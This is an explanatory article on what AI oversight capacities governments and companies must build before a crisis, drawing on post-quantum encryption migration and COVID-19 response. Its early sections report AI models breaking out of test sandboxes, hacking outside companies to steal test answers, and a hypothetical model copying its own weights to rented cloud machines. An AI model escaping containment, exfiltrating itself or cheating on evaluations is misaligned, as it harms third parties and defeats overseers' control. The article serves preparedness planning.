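# AI oversight capacities that must exist before a crisis

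## What AI oversight consists of and what a crisis would demand of it

AI oversight is the work of finding out what an artificial intelligence system can do and is doing, and correcting, restricting or stopping it where necessary. Companies, governments and a few independent testing organisations do this work. Oversight capacity consists of the people, equipment, information, legal powers and habits that let someone inside or outside an AI company see what a system is doing and act on it. A crisis is a period in which serious harm is under way or close and people must make decisions faster than normal procedures allow. Governments and companies could put together some oversight capacity within days of a crisis starting, but other parts must exist beforehand because they take years to build, however much anyone spends.

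The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To train a model, a developer runs a program that works through an enormous quantity of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers, step by step, to improve the model's outputs. These numbers, called weights, form a very large file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) quotes an explanation that the weights deserve special protection because they condense all the data, research and computing that went into training, so a thief could in some cases use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make.

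Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and also the amount of calculation they perform. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of specialised chips. Running one copy takes far fewer, and cloud providers rent such chips by the hour. Many current models also work as agents, pursuing a goal by writing and running commands on a computer themselves. An agent can do things on a network that no person told it to do.

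### Who oversees frontier models now

The developers' own safety teams come first, because nobody else has as much access. They test new models, monitor how models behave inside the company and apply written policies on what to do if a model becomes too dangerous. Their record in 2026 is mixed. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Experts cited in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) thought the models might have crossed into a risk category for which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause development. Anthropic then found that several of its Claude models had hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, as early as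 April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Some governments have technical institutes that test models. The best funded is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The article also cites two former officials who said that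 staff had recently begun to report informally to a White House office.

Larger agencies than CAISSI also have roles in AI oversight. Executive Order 14409 puts the Treasury in charge of securing the deployment of frontier models, working with the departments of defence and homeland security and consulting NIST, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the classified tests that determine which models the order covers. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order disclaims any power to license or pre-approve models, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as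 concerns about threats mount*. In October, President Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

Outside evaluators work with both companies and governments. METR, a nonprofit, tests what frontier models can do and how often they cheat. Irregular runs security tests for OpenAI. Scale AI built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISSI to measure how much a model helps a novice with knowledge that could be used for good or harm.

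Finally, regulators can impose duties on developers. The EU's AI Act, California's SB-53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) all require developers to report incidents. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) observes that each of these laws assumes someone receiving the reports can work out what caused the incident, contain it and repair the damage. A duty to report does not guarantee that anyone has this ability.

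No US government body oversees the AI models that companies use only internally, according to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In early 2026, those models were about two months ahead of anything the public could use.

### An escaped copy, hour by hour

Mengesha and colleagues propose a quick test of a state's readiness. They imagine an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect it if it happened today, which agency would be responsible for it, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. The hypothetical case below adds a timeline in hours.

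At hour zero, a security engineer at an AI company tracing an odd data transfer discovers that a copy of the company's newest, unreleased model is running on computers rented from a cloud provider in another country. The rental began six days earlier. The engineer cannot tell whether a thief took the weights or whether the model, working as an agent, sent them out itself.

Six days is a realistic delay. Hugging Face made its intrusion public on 16 July, before OpenAI said anything, as Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, recounts. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI learned of its own models' escape from that announcement, roughly a week after the event, according to CNAS. Detection can go a good deal better. On 28 July security monitoring at UK AISI picked up unusual data transfers during the institute's evaluations, and staff isolated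 the machines and contained the activity within about an hour, by OpenAI's account. (The hour runs from detection. How long the transfers had been going on is another question.)

By hour two the executives and lawyers know, and somebody has to decide whom to call. The candidates in Washington alone include CAISSI, the NSA, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security, the new Super Intelligence Force and the police agencies, which Hugging Face turned to in July. Somebody also has to call the cloud provider and the government of the country where the computers are located. Wasil and colleagues describe a separate scenario in which worried employees at a company could raise the alarm but do not know whom to contact or what would make an official take them seriously.

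Around hour five, the provider confirms that the account exists, and the next step is to find out whether there are others. A frontier model needs a substantial group of advanced chips to run at a useful speed, which limits where a second copy could run. That helps only a searcher who knows where those chips are and who is renting them. Each provider can check its own customers, but a search across all providers requires either a common record or the right to demand one.

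By hour ten officials want to know how alarmed to be. The company still holds the original weights and can test them, but officials need to know what the model can do without the filters and monitors that the company wraps around its products, because that is how it runs on the rented machines. An outside evaluator who has never worked with the model would have to start from scratch. The findings affect the response, because closing one account may achieve little if the model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, as OpenAI's models did in July.

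At hour sixteen, someone proposes switching the machines off. If the provider agrees, the shutdown takes minutes. But the provider may hesitate because the customer is paying and the story sounds far-fetched, or because its own government wants to examine the model first. An official would then need the legal power to compel a shutdown, and would need to know that she has it. Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and would not give her that power, so she would have to look for it in other laws, perhaps for the first time.

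Wasil and colleagues consider a related emergency, in which an AI system is rapidly speeding up AI research. They recommend that in the first 48 hours the US government halt work on the system, secure its weights, and bring together AI experts and national security experts. For the escaped copy, securing the weights would come six days too late. Each of the remaining questions requires a separate capacity.

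| Question | What an answer rests on | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices, and how soon? | Locks on the weights, and alarms that go off when the weights move | Protection of model weights |
| Whom does the company tell? | A known contact with the authority to pass the news upward | Incident channel |
| Where could the copy run? | Knowledge of where large groups of chips are and who rents them | Records of computing power |
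| What can the model do? | Ready-made tests, and people who can run them at short notice | Evaluation team |
| Who may order a shutdown? | A power in law, and practice in using it | Legal powers with rehearsed procedures |

The capacities depend on each other. A minister with perfect power to shut systems down can do nothing about a copy that nobody has noticed, or about a second copy that nobody can find. In a pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 government functions they had rated, and they conclude that a state with only part of the set "may effectively hold nothing". That seems too strong for the case above, where closing the one known account would at least give responders more time. But they are right that a missing capacity makes the others less useful, so money spent on the strongest does little while the weakest is missing.

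### Capability and capacity, prevention and response

People often use "capability" and "capacity" interchangeably. Mengesha and colleagues keep them apart. A capability, in their usage, is a function that a state must be able to perform on some target, for example containing a model that is already in use. Capacity is how much of that function a particular government has. (AI researchers also say "capability" for what a model can do, which is a third thing and a regular source of confusion.)

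An escaped copy of an AI model would require the same capabilities from the British and American governments, but their capacities differ. CNAS puts UK AISI's budget at about $88 million a year, with priority access to more than $2 billion worth of national compute, and the budget of its American counterpart, CAISI, at roughly $10 million. Budgets are a crude measure of capacity, since CAISI's does not include the NSA's part in testing. Capacity also depends on where the computers are, because a state can more easily cut off those in its own territory. Mengesha and colleagues map only the capabilities and leave the audit of each government's capacity to later work.

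Preventing a crisis is different work from responding to one, even where the same office does both. If the threat is theft of a model's weights, prevention means securing the weights, and response means finding the stolen copy and shutting it down. Wasil and colleagues put nearly all the effort for this threat into prevention, arguing that nobody can "unrelease" weights once other people have them.

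*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that the field has leaned too far that way and neglected what happens afterwards. It divides response into containment, which halts an incident by cutting off the computers, networks or power that a system depends on, and threat neutralisation, which removes the threat before anyone lifts the containment. If officials lift it too soon, they face the same threat again. Suspending the rental account would contain the escaped copy. Neutralising the threat would mean establishing that no dormant copy remains on another machine, which could take months and might never be certain.

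Gruetzemacher writes only about catastrophes. He uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Others use the term whenever a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The Hugging Face intrusion fell well short of the stricter definition. The escaped copy could meet the looser definition at hour zero and the stricter one by the end of the week, depending on how many copies there turn out to be.

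### The claim that the tools must come first

The current wording of the central claim comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its *Planning and Preparedness* says that a recurring finding of its work on advanced AI is that the tools and plans for a crisis "must be developed long before that crisis arrives". RAND has also put officials and experts through simulated emergencies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which a mock National Security Council had to recommend an American response to an AI crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. Such exercises are good at showing which tools officials look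 for and do not find, but less good at showing how long those tools would take to make.

The claim that oversight capacities must exist before a crisis is a few years old. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* argued that governance lacked the mechanisms and institutions to prevent misuse and recklessness. Wasil and colleagues followed in July 2024 with ten recommendations to the US government for filling such gaps. These included regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline whose operators would recognise an AI emergency, resident inspectors at the companies like those at nuclear plants, a dedicated emergency unit, regular drills, and security for model weights before anyone builds a sufficiently capable system. They modelled their approach on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they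 will come.

Several organisations published work on preparing for AI crises in 2025. At RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urged governments to protect model weights and developers to improve their safety culture in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) argues that a wait-and-see approach will fail for many AI risks because effective countermeasures take time to develop. By the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026).

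This general claim is hard to act on because some capabilities take much longer to build than others. A government could probably staff a hotline in weeks, but resident inspectors would take longer because they would need a legal right of entry, security clearances and rare training. Mengesha and colleagues begin to separate the two kinds by asking whether a competent government could field each capability within the time a scenario allows, with no specific preparation. They rated 13 capabilities from a list of 65 and judged that all but one would generally need preparation. This supports the claim only weakly, because the researchers assigned the ratings themselves, at most two per capability, and say they hold the results lightly. Their yes-or-no question also does not measure how many months a capability takes to build when money is plentiful, or how many months of warning a government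 could expect.

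## Build time, warning time and the test for what must come first

A planner can replace Mengesha and colleagues' yes-or-no question with a comparison of durations. Build time is the shortest time from a decision to a working capacity when money and political support are plentiful. Warning time runs from a signal that decision-makers act on to the start of the harm. Many capacities still help after the harm has started, so the comparison also needs the useful period, which runs from the start of the harm until the capacity would no longer make a difference. A government or company has to build a capacity ahead of the crisis if

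build time > warning time + useful period.

Suppose a team that can trace rented chips takes nine months to build, officials get three months' warning of a crisis, and tracing helps only during the first month of the crisis. If officials start building the team when the warning comes, it will be ready five months too late, so they have to start at least five months before the warning.

Warning time can be negative. In the hypothetical case of the escaped copy, the signal came six days after the copy started running. If the model would have spread beyond recovery by the tenth day, responders had only four days of the ten-day useful period left. Alarms that detected the transfer after one day would have given them nine. Better detection therefore makes the test easier to meet for every other capacity, which is a good reason to build detection early.

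None of these durations is easy to estimate. For build time, a planner can list the steps, work out which must wait for others, and add up the longest chain. The slowest steps in that chain are the long-lead items. The time that similar work took in past emergencies is better evidence than ordinary schedules, because the people who wrote those schedules were seldom in a hurry. The useful period depends on the action. Locks on model weights help only until a thief has the file, but an order to close a rented computing account helps for as long as the stolen copy stays on it.

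Warning time is the hardest to estimate. It starts later than people tend to assume, when somebody with authority acts, which may be years after the first expert raises the alarm. A planner also needs a range, since an average can mislead. For example, if a capacity takes 18 months to build and the typical warning is 24 months, a government that waits will still be caught unprepared whenever the warning is shorter than 18 months, which might be one crisis in four.

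### Mosca's inequality and the encryption warning

Cryptographers have used a version of this test for about a decade. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do some calculations far faster, could solve them. *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) warned that organisations would have to replace their encryption before anyone built such a machine, and sooner still where data must stay secret for a long time. *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk* (Mosca, 2017) gives the rule that organisations should worry if X + Y > Z, where X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years the migration to new encryption will take, and Z is the number of years until someone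 can break the old encryption.

X is in the formula because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once the encryption is broken. An organisation sends its last message under the old encryption in year Y, and that message has to stay secret until year Y + X. In the terms used above, Y is the build time, Z is the warning time, and the useful period is minus X, because the new encryption protects every message only if it is in place at least X years before the old encryption is broken.

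On 2 December 2026 Z became much harder to estimate. The NSA (2026) advised owners of national security systems, the government networks that handle classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Its new reason was that "frontier SI companies" had privately disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. (SI, for super intelligence, is what US agencies now call AI.) The NSA did not say which encryption was affected. The NSA and two other US cyber agencies said in a joint statement the same day that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

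Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws have always been in the underlying mathematics, so Z may have been shorter than anyone outside a few secret agencies believed. They do not affect NIST's published post-quantum standards.

Some numbers can be put into the formula. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 gave US federal agencies until 2030, instead of 2035, to finish migrating, which leaves about four years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, at most about 0.6 years away. For industrial and embedded equipment, *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) bases its estimates of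 migration time on product lifetimes of 10 to more than 20 years; the table uses 15. For Z, Mosca estimated in 2015 that there was an even chance that someone would break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, by 2031, which is five years from now. The last column shows the result if the AI discoveries cut Z to two years. That figure and the secrecy periods are invented for illustration.

| System | X (secrecy) | Y (migration) | X + Y | If Z = 5 years | If Z = 2 years |
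|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's research plans | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | In time | In time |
| Federal agency's login system | 0 | 4 | 4 | In time | Too late |
| Federal trade-negotiation files | 10 | 4 | 14 | Too late | Too late |
| Factory controller that checks the source of its software updates | 0 | 15 | 15 | Too late | Too late |

The trade files and the factory controller both fail the test. A faster migration would fix the problem for the controller, but nothing would fully protect the files, because even if the agency switched overnight, X alone would be ten years and Z only five. Any file that an adversary has copied since the end of 2021 would become readable while it still mattered, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The December warning may also have changed the result for the login system, whose four-year schedule was adequate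 under the old estimate of Z but could now be two years too slow.

Nobody outside a small circle knows Z, but the inequality takes a single number for it. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) criticises the inequality as a yes-or-no rule applied to a point estimate. *GAUGE* (2026) treats the timing of a migration as a problem of when to stop waiting. The best policy is to migrate once the probability that the code will break passes a threshold, and Mosca's inequality is the special case with no uncertainty. Anyone who publishes a deadline has therefore made a judgement about probability, whether or not they say so. On Mosca's estimates, an organisation that planned to be safe by 2026 accepted a one-in-seven risk that the code would break first, and one that planned for 2031 accepted an even chance. Planners of AI oversight take the same kind of risk when they decide how much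 warning to count on.

### Preparing the slow parts early

Anthropic and OpenAI had previously expected their own migration to finish "several years out". If they meet the new date of mid-2027, they will have cut years of work to a few months. This is possible partly because the old schedule probably reflected their priorities rather than the shortest time the work could take. But the slowest part of the work was also already complete. NIST standardised the first post-quantum algorithms in 2024, as *Quantum Horizon* (2026) notes. Cryptographers come to trust an algorithm only after many people have tried and failed to break it, which takes years. A company that first had to invent and test its own replacement could hardly have promised to finish by mid-2027, however determined it was.

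Preparation means completing the slow steps in advance, so that only the activation time remains, which is the time needed to switch the capacity on. For example, suppose a government wants the power to shut down a data centre. The legislature needs twelve months to pass the law, an agency needs three more to write procedures and train its officials, and the provider needs two hours to comply with an order. The build time from nothing is fifteen months, but if the government completes the first two steps in advance, only the two-hour activation time remains.

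Preparation is enough if the power can be activated within the time available, which is the warning time plus the useful period. With two years, the government in this example could start from nothing. With a week, it would need the law and the training already in place, but could leave the power unused until the warning comes. With ten minutes, even a prepared power would be too slow, and the government would need a standing capacity, such as an automatic cut-off or a team already on shift. An activation target of this kind would suit the protection of model weights at SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels.

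The NSA tells organisations to make sure their systems have spare processing power and memory so that they can change encryption algorithms again later, which helps keep activation time short. They may have to change again, because on 30 November Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Otto reports that, according to the company, the method does not break them in practice, and NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards after assessing the results. An organisation with adaptable systems does not have to decide today whether the standards will hold. Some devices cannot adapt, because the manufacturer builds the algorithm into the hardware that checks whether software is genuine. The NSA wants buyers of these devices to demand the new algorithms at purchase, since the only later remedy may be to replace the device.

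Prepared capacities also decay. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, compare a company's know-how to the water in a bathtub. Spending on research is the tap, and the leak is knowledge going out of date. The company can open the tap at once, but the level takes time to rise, and it falls again if the tap stays closed. A contact list for an AI emergency goes out of date quickly because people change jobs. A planner should therefore measure activation time with repeated drills, since last year's result may no longer hold.

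### Why money does not always buy time

Some steps must be done in order. An organisation cannot replace its old encryption before it knows where that encryption is, which is why the NSA's instructions begin with an inventory. Often a step also depends on other organisations. Websites prove their identity with digital signatures, and a site cannot rely on a post-quantum signature until its visitors' browsers can check one. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* cites a 2026 industry report that found no browser able to do so, and concludes that signatures will take longer to replace than the methods computers use to agree on secret keys. A website owner with unlimited money would still have to wait for the browser makers, so extra spending shortens the process only if it goes to the slowest step.

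The software engineer Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large programming project at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Only the people already doing the work can teach the newcomers, which leaves them less time for the work itself. The team also has more coordinating to do, because five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and twenty people form 190. Brooks's law, as programmers call it, is a rule of thumb and applies mainly to work that, unlike answering telephones, cannot be divided into independent pieces. Working out why an AI model behaved as it did is hard to divide in this way, so a hundred extra engineers could not do it quickly unless AI systems could do much of the explaining and coordinating.

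People also learn less when they rush. Dierickx and Cool use the term "time compression diseconomies" for the general pattern, in which the same total effort achieves less when people squeeze it into less time. In their example, a business student learns less from a one-year course than from a two-year one, even if the school doubles everything except the time. They say crash research programmes also typically achieve less than programmes that spend less each year over a proportionally longer period.

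The evidence on how common this effect is remains mixed. Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021), in *The origins of time compression diseconomies*, studied fertility clinics in the United Kingdom and found that those that built up experience fastest improved their success rates more slowly. The effect was stronger at clinics that mainly treated complex cases and weaker at clinics that employed someone to coordinate the specialists. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, studied 459 oil and gas projects and found the effect in only 12% of them. Most would have cost less if the company had built them faster, with an average saving of $6.3 million for each month cut.

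The oil and gas result shows that many companies working at ordinary speeds had slack to remove, so a slow project does not prove that a faster one is impossible. It does not show what would happen if a company tried to finish a four-year project in six months. The clinics are a closer match for a team that tests AI models, because both learn from one difficult case after another. Dierickx and Cool say that many kinds of accumulation do not resist hurrying, so anyone who claims that a particular capacity does should be able to say why.

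Tacit skill, the kind that people cannot fully write down, is one such reason. Dierickx and Cool note that a company can hire general labour on the market, but employees learn company-specific skills on the job. Sometimes even a successful organisation cannot identify what made it good, so nobody can copy it from a manual. An experienced investigator of AI incidents may recognise a faulty test from a detail that a capable newcomer would miss. A government can hire such a person away from another employer in a week, but only if someone has already done the work for long enough.

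Vetting adds another kind of delay. Before a company lets outsiders near its model weights, or an agency shows them secret intelligence, someone has to check their history, finances and foreign contacts. More investigators would shorten the queue, but they would still have to wait for replies from former employers and foreign governments. An official can waive the checks in an emergency, but model weights are a valuable target, and a spy could take advantage of the waiver to get access.

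Trust between organisations takes longer still. Dierickx and Cool cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that nobody can really buy trust, because anyone who has to buy it already doubts what they are getting. People earn it through a record of honest dealing. Without that record, people lose some of their warning time deciding whether to believe the warning, as the encryption case shows. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that much of the cryptography community regards the NSA as a malicious actor, yet the NSA has been the most useful source of technical information about the weaknesses. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, has said very little, and specialists have resorted to guessing which algorithms the discoveries affect.

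Finally, some data exist only if someone collects them at the time. If a cloud provider keeps no record of who rented which machines last month, investigators cannot create that record afterwards. Similarly, a security team can recognise an odd transfer if it has watched an AI company's network for a year, but not if it arrives on the day of the theft, because it does not know what normal traffic looks like. Extra funding cannot speed up that observation.

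### Three meanings of "cannot"

People who say that a government cannot build something during a crisis may mean that it is physically impossible, that the result would be too poor to rely on, or that somebody with power would not allow it. Each problem has a different remedy, so it matters which one they mean.

The missing rental records and the trade files that an adversary has already copied are both cases of physical impossibility. No emergency budget or change of law can recover the records or undo the copying. The only remedy is to act earlier or, if it is already too late, to plan for the loss.

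Poor quality is more common, and harder to see in advance. In his 2017 slides, Mosca warns that rushing a migration to new encryption will be expensive and disruptive and will "lead to vulnerable implementations". An organisation could meet its deadline and still have encryption that an ordinary hacker can get through. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to an upgrade as large as the worldwide correction of computer date errors before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and that important systems will go down in the process. For the test, build time therefore depends on what counts as "working". A government could assemble some sort of evaluation team in a week, but if officials would act on the team's findings, build time should include the time it takes for those findings to become reliable enough to act on.

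Permission is the obstacle for two of the largest cryptocurrencies. *Quantum Horizon* modelled how long Bitcoin and Ethereum would need to adopt post-quantum signatures. With a prompt start in 2026, both would finish between about 2029 and 2031, comfortably before even an optimistic date of 2035 for a quantum computer that could break the old ones. The only dangerous case in its main set of scenarios combined an early machine with a start delayed until about 2033. The technical work is manageable, but nobody can order the users of either network to begin, so the real constraint is whether they can agree. (The paper appeared in June, before the AI discoveries, which may have made its dates too comfortable.)

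Build time, as defined above, assumes plentiful political support, so it leaves out the delay in getting permission. A planner should estimate that delay separately and add it to the build time. If an official can shut down a data centre in two hours but needs three weeks to find out whether the law lets her, the shutdown takes about three weeks. Unlike physical impossibility, a lack of permission can disappear overnight when people are frightened enough, so it is the weakest reason for calling a capacity impossible to build in a crisis. But a government that relies on this is betting that people will become frightened before most of the harm is done.

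### When one capacity takes another's staff

The test as stated is applied to one capacity at a time, so it can give the wrong answer. For example, a country might have twelve people who understand a certain frontier model well enough to work on it in an emergency. Finding out what an escaped copy can do would take eight of them three days, and so would tracking down and shutting off its other copies. If responders have four days, each job passes the test, but doing both at once would take sixteen people. Doing one after the other would take six days.

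Either capacity alone would be available in time, but the crisis needs both. A capacity's build time should therefore be the time it takes to build while every other capacity that the same crisis requires is also at work. By that definition, one of the two jobs takes six days and fails the test.

In this example, there must be four more people with the right knowledge before the crisis, but neither team needs to exist as an organisation by then. This requires much less than building both teams now, and a planner who considered each team separately would miss it. Cross-training could achieve the same thing, as could a method that lets six people do the work of eight.

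Borrowing staff does little harm when their usual work can wait. If an institute takes researchers off a report due next spring, the main effect is a late report. Borrowing does more harm when the lender is also responding to the crisis. The harm can be out of proportion to the number of people borrowed, because the most useful people to borrow are often those who know the lender's systems best. Their replacements have to learn from whoever is left, as Brooks described.

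Such conflicts are probably typical of AI emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues found that a loss-of-control crisis can require nearly every government function at once. Few people understand frontier models, and most of them work for a handful of companies. A government can easily check for the problem by listing who would do each task in its emergency plans and looking for anyone who appears twice.

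## What could and could not be scaled up during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest thing on record to a large trial of how long capacities take to build when money and political support are plentiful. The UK government and the devolved administrations spent about £42.3 billion on protective equipment, ventilators and testing between January 2020 and June 2022, according to *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026). The report comes from the public inquiry into the British response, chaired by Heather Hallett, a former judge. Britain's record is the fullest to judge by, because few countries have examined their own in as much detail.

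Officials activated emergency contracts for protective equipment on 31 January 2020, and the first wave peaked in April. Anything that took more than about ten weeks to build therefore missed that peak. It could still help later, since the pandemic lasted another two years.

### Testing for a new virus

Laboratories can devise a test for a new virus soon after its genome is published. Public Health England (PHE), then the infectious disease agency, had one in January 2020. Evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) puts testing capacity at 2,100 a day on 8 March and 10,949 on 27 March, a doubling about every eight days. But infections in Britain were doubling every three or four days for much of that month, so the laboratories fell further behind even as they expanded. Widespread community testing stopped in March, which left ministers with little data on how the virus was spreading, according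 to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*.

Public Health England (PHE) had no plan for mass testing. Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that it had no major commercial purchasing operation and no scheme for obtaining more capacity in an emergency. Lord Bethell, a health minister from March 2020, praised its "fabulous scientists" but told the Inquiry that it had no reach into the companies that make tests, no data system to build on and no local arm. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the Inquiry that for both testing and tracing "there was no capacity for expansion to industrial scale".

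In the United States, the first problem was the quality of the test kits. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, began work on a kit in mid-January. In February it sent thousands of faulty tests to 48 public health laboratories, according to BuzzFeed News. Laboratories have to verify a kit before using it on patients, and some could not verify this one. The inspector general's office at the US health department (HHS OIG) found weaknesses in how the CDC had developed the kit, but also noted that the CDC had a viable kit within two months of the publication of the virus's genome.

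Two months is quick by ordinary standards, but the fault did so much damage because the country had few other tests to use. Until 29 February 2020, federal emergency rules barred hospital and university laboratories from using their own tests without prior authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to HHS OIG, federal agencies had set up a task force on emergency testing in February 2019, and COVID-19 was its first emergency. The United States therefore had a coordinating body a year in advance, but nobody yet knew whether it worked.

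South Korea had learned from an outbreak of MERS, a more lethal coronavirus. A traveller returning from the Middle East brought it into the country's hospitals in May 2015, and 38 people died. Hallett writes that a network of public and private laboratories, which could expand testing quickly, was key to the response. After the outbreak, South Korea changed its rules so that regulators could authorise a test in an emergency without waiting for the usual approval. On 27 January 2020, with four known cases in the country, officials asked manufacturers to start making tests. They authorised the first on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorised the CDC's kit.

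South Korea was therefore no faster to its first authorised test. Its advantage was that other manufacturers could get their tests authorised by the same procedure, so a fault in one kit would not have stopped the rest. British officials had a chance to learn this. Exercise Alice, a 2016 rehearsal of a MERS outbreak in England, led to a recommendation for a briefing paper on the South Korean response, but nobody completed it.

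### Contact tracing in England

Contact tracers telephone people who have tested positive, ask whom they have met, and tell those contacts to isolate. England had only small teams for this work. The government built a national service "from scratch", in the words of the National Audit Office's *The government’s approach to test and trace in England* (2020), and launched it on 28 May 2020. (The National Audit Office, or NAO, checks public spending for Parliament.)

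Hiring was quicker than the rest of the scale-up. In May the health department signed contracts worth up to £720 million for 18,000 call handlers. By mid-June the call handlers were working for 1% of their paid hours, and almost 3,000 clinical staff for 4%, according to City AM's *Spending watchdog urges government to ‘stop throwing money’*. The contracts ran for three months and did not let the department reduce staff numbers.

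Idle tracers alone do not prove that the service failed. Infections had fallen by June, and an emergency service needs spare staff to cope with the next wave. The service's own target was for tracers to be busy half the time. But the National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021) records that between November 2020 and May 2021, a period that included a very deadly winter wave, the daily share of time tracers were busy never rose above 49% and fell as low as 11%. A national shortage of callers evidently did not hold the service back.

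The main obstacles lay outside the call centres. Tracers could help only if testing found the infected person and that person answered the telephone and named contacts. Up to 4 November 2020, the service reached 630,000 of the 850,000 people who had tested positive. It traced 66% of close contacts, short of the 80% it needed to be effective, according to ICAEW's *Test and trace in England falls short despite £22bn budget* (2020). If the people it never reached had as many contacts as the others, it found about half of the contacts of everyone who tested positive (0.74 × 0.66 = 0.49). It found none of the contacts of infected people who never took a test. The Inquiry found that people asked to isolate received too little financial support, so some contacts who answered probably still went to work.

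Tracing was also a small part of the cost. NHS Test and Trace, which ran both programmes, spent £13.5 billion in 2020–21, including £10.4 billion on testing and £0.9 billion on tracing, Med-Tech News reports. Testing grew much more. The NAO found that by late May 2021 the service had distributed 691 million rapid tests but had results for only 96 million. Many people surely tested themselves at home without reporting the result, so the remaining 86% were not all wasted, but the government could not tell how many were.

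### Protective equipment and the influenza plan

From 2005 until COVID-19, the British government's register of national risks ranked pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was also for influenza. The *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the focus on one type and scale of influenza pandemic was wrong.

The focus on influenza shaped the national stockpile of masks, gloves and aprons. Officials planned for a single 15-week wave, and for hospital staff treating patients with symptoms. But the first wave of COVID-19 lasted about six months, people without symptoms spread the virus, and care homes needed equipment as badly as hospitals did. The focus on influenza probably also helps explain the lack of plans for mass testing, since influenza tends to spread too fast for tracing to contain it.

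Preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus explains only part of the shortage, because gloves and aprons are useful against both. In October 2019, England held 21.9% of its target for aprons and 24.4% for gloves. Of the 3.8 million masks it held in January 2020, officials expected only about a third to be usable by April. Wales had no in-date high-grade masks. Once the virus arrived, central stocks provided at most two weeks' worth of equipment, according to National Audit Office findings reported in Healthcare Leader. A severe influenza pandemic that year would also have exhausted the stockpile. The government had set it up after the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but most of the equipment had a shelf life of five years and nobody had reliably replaced it.

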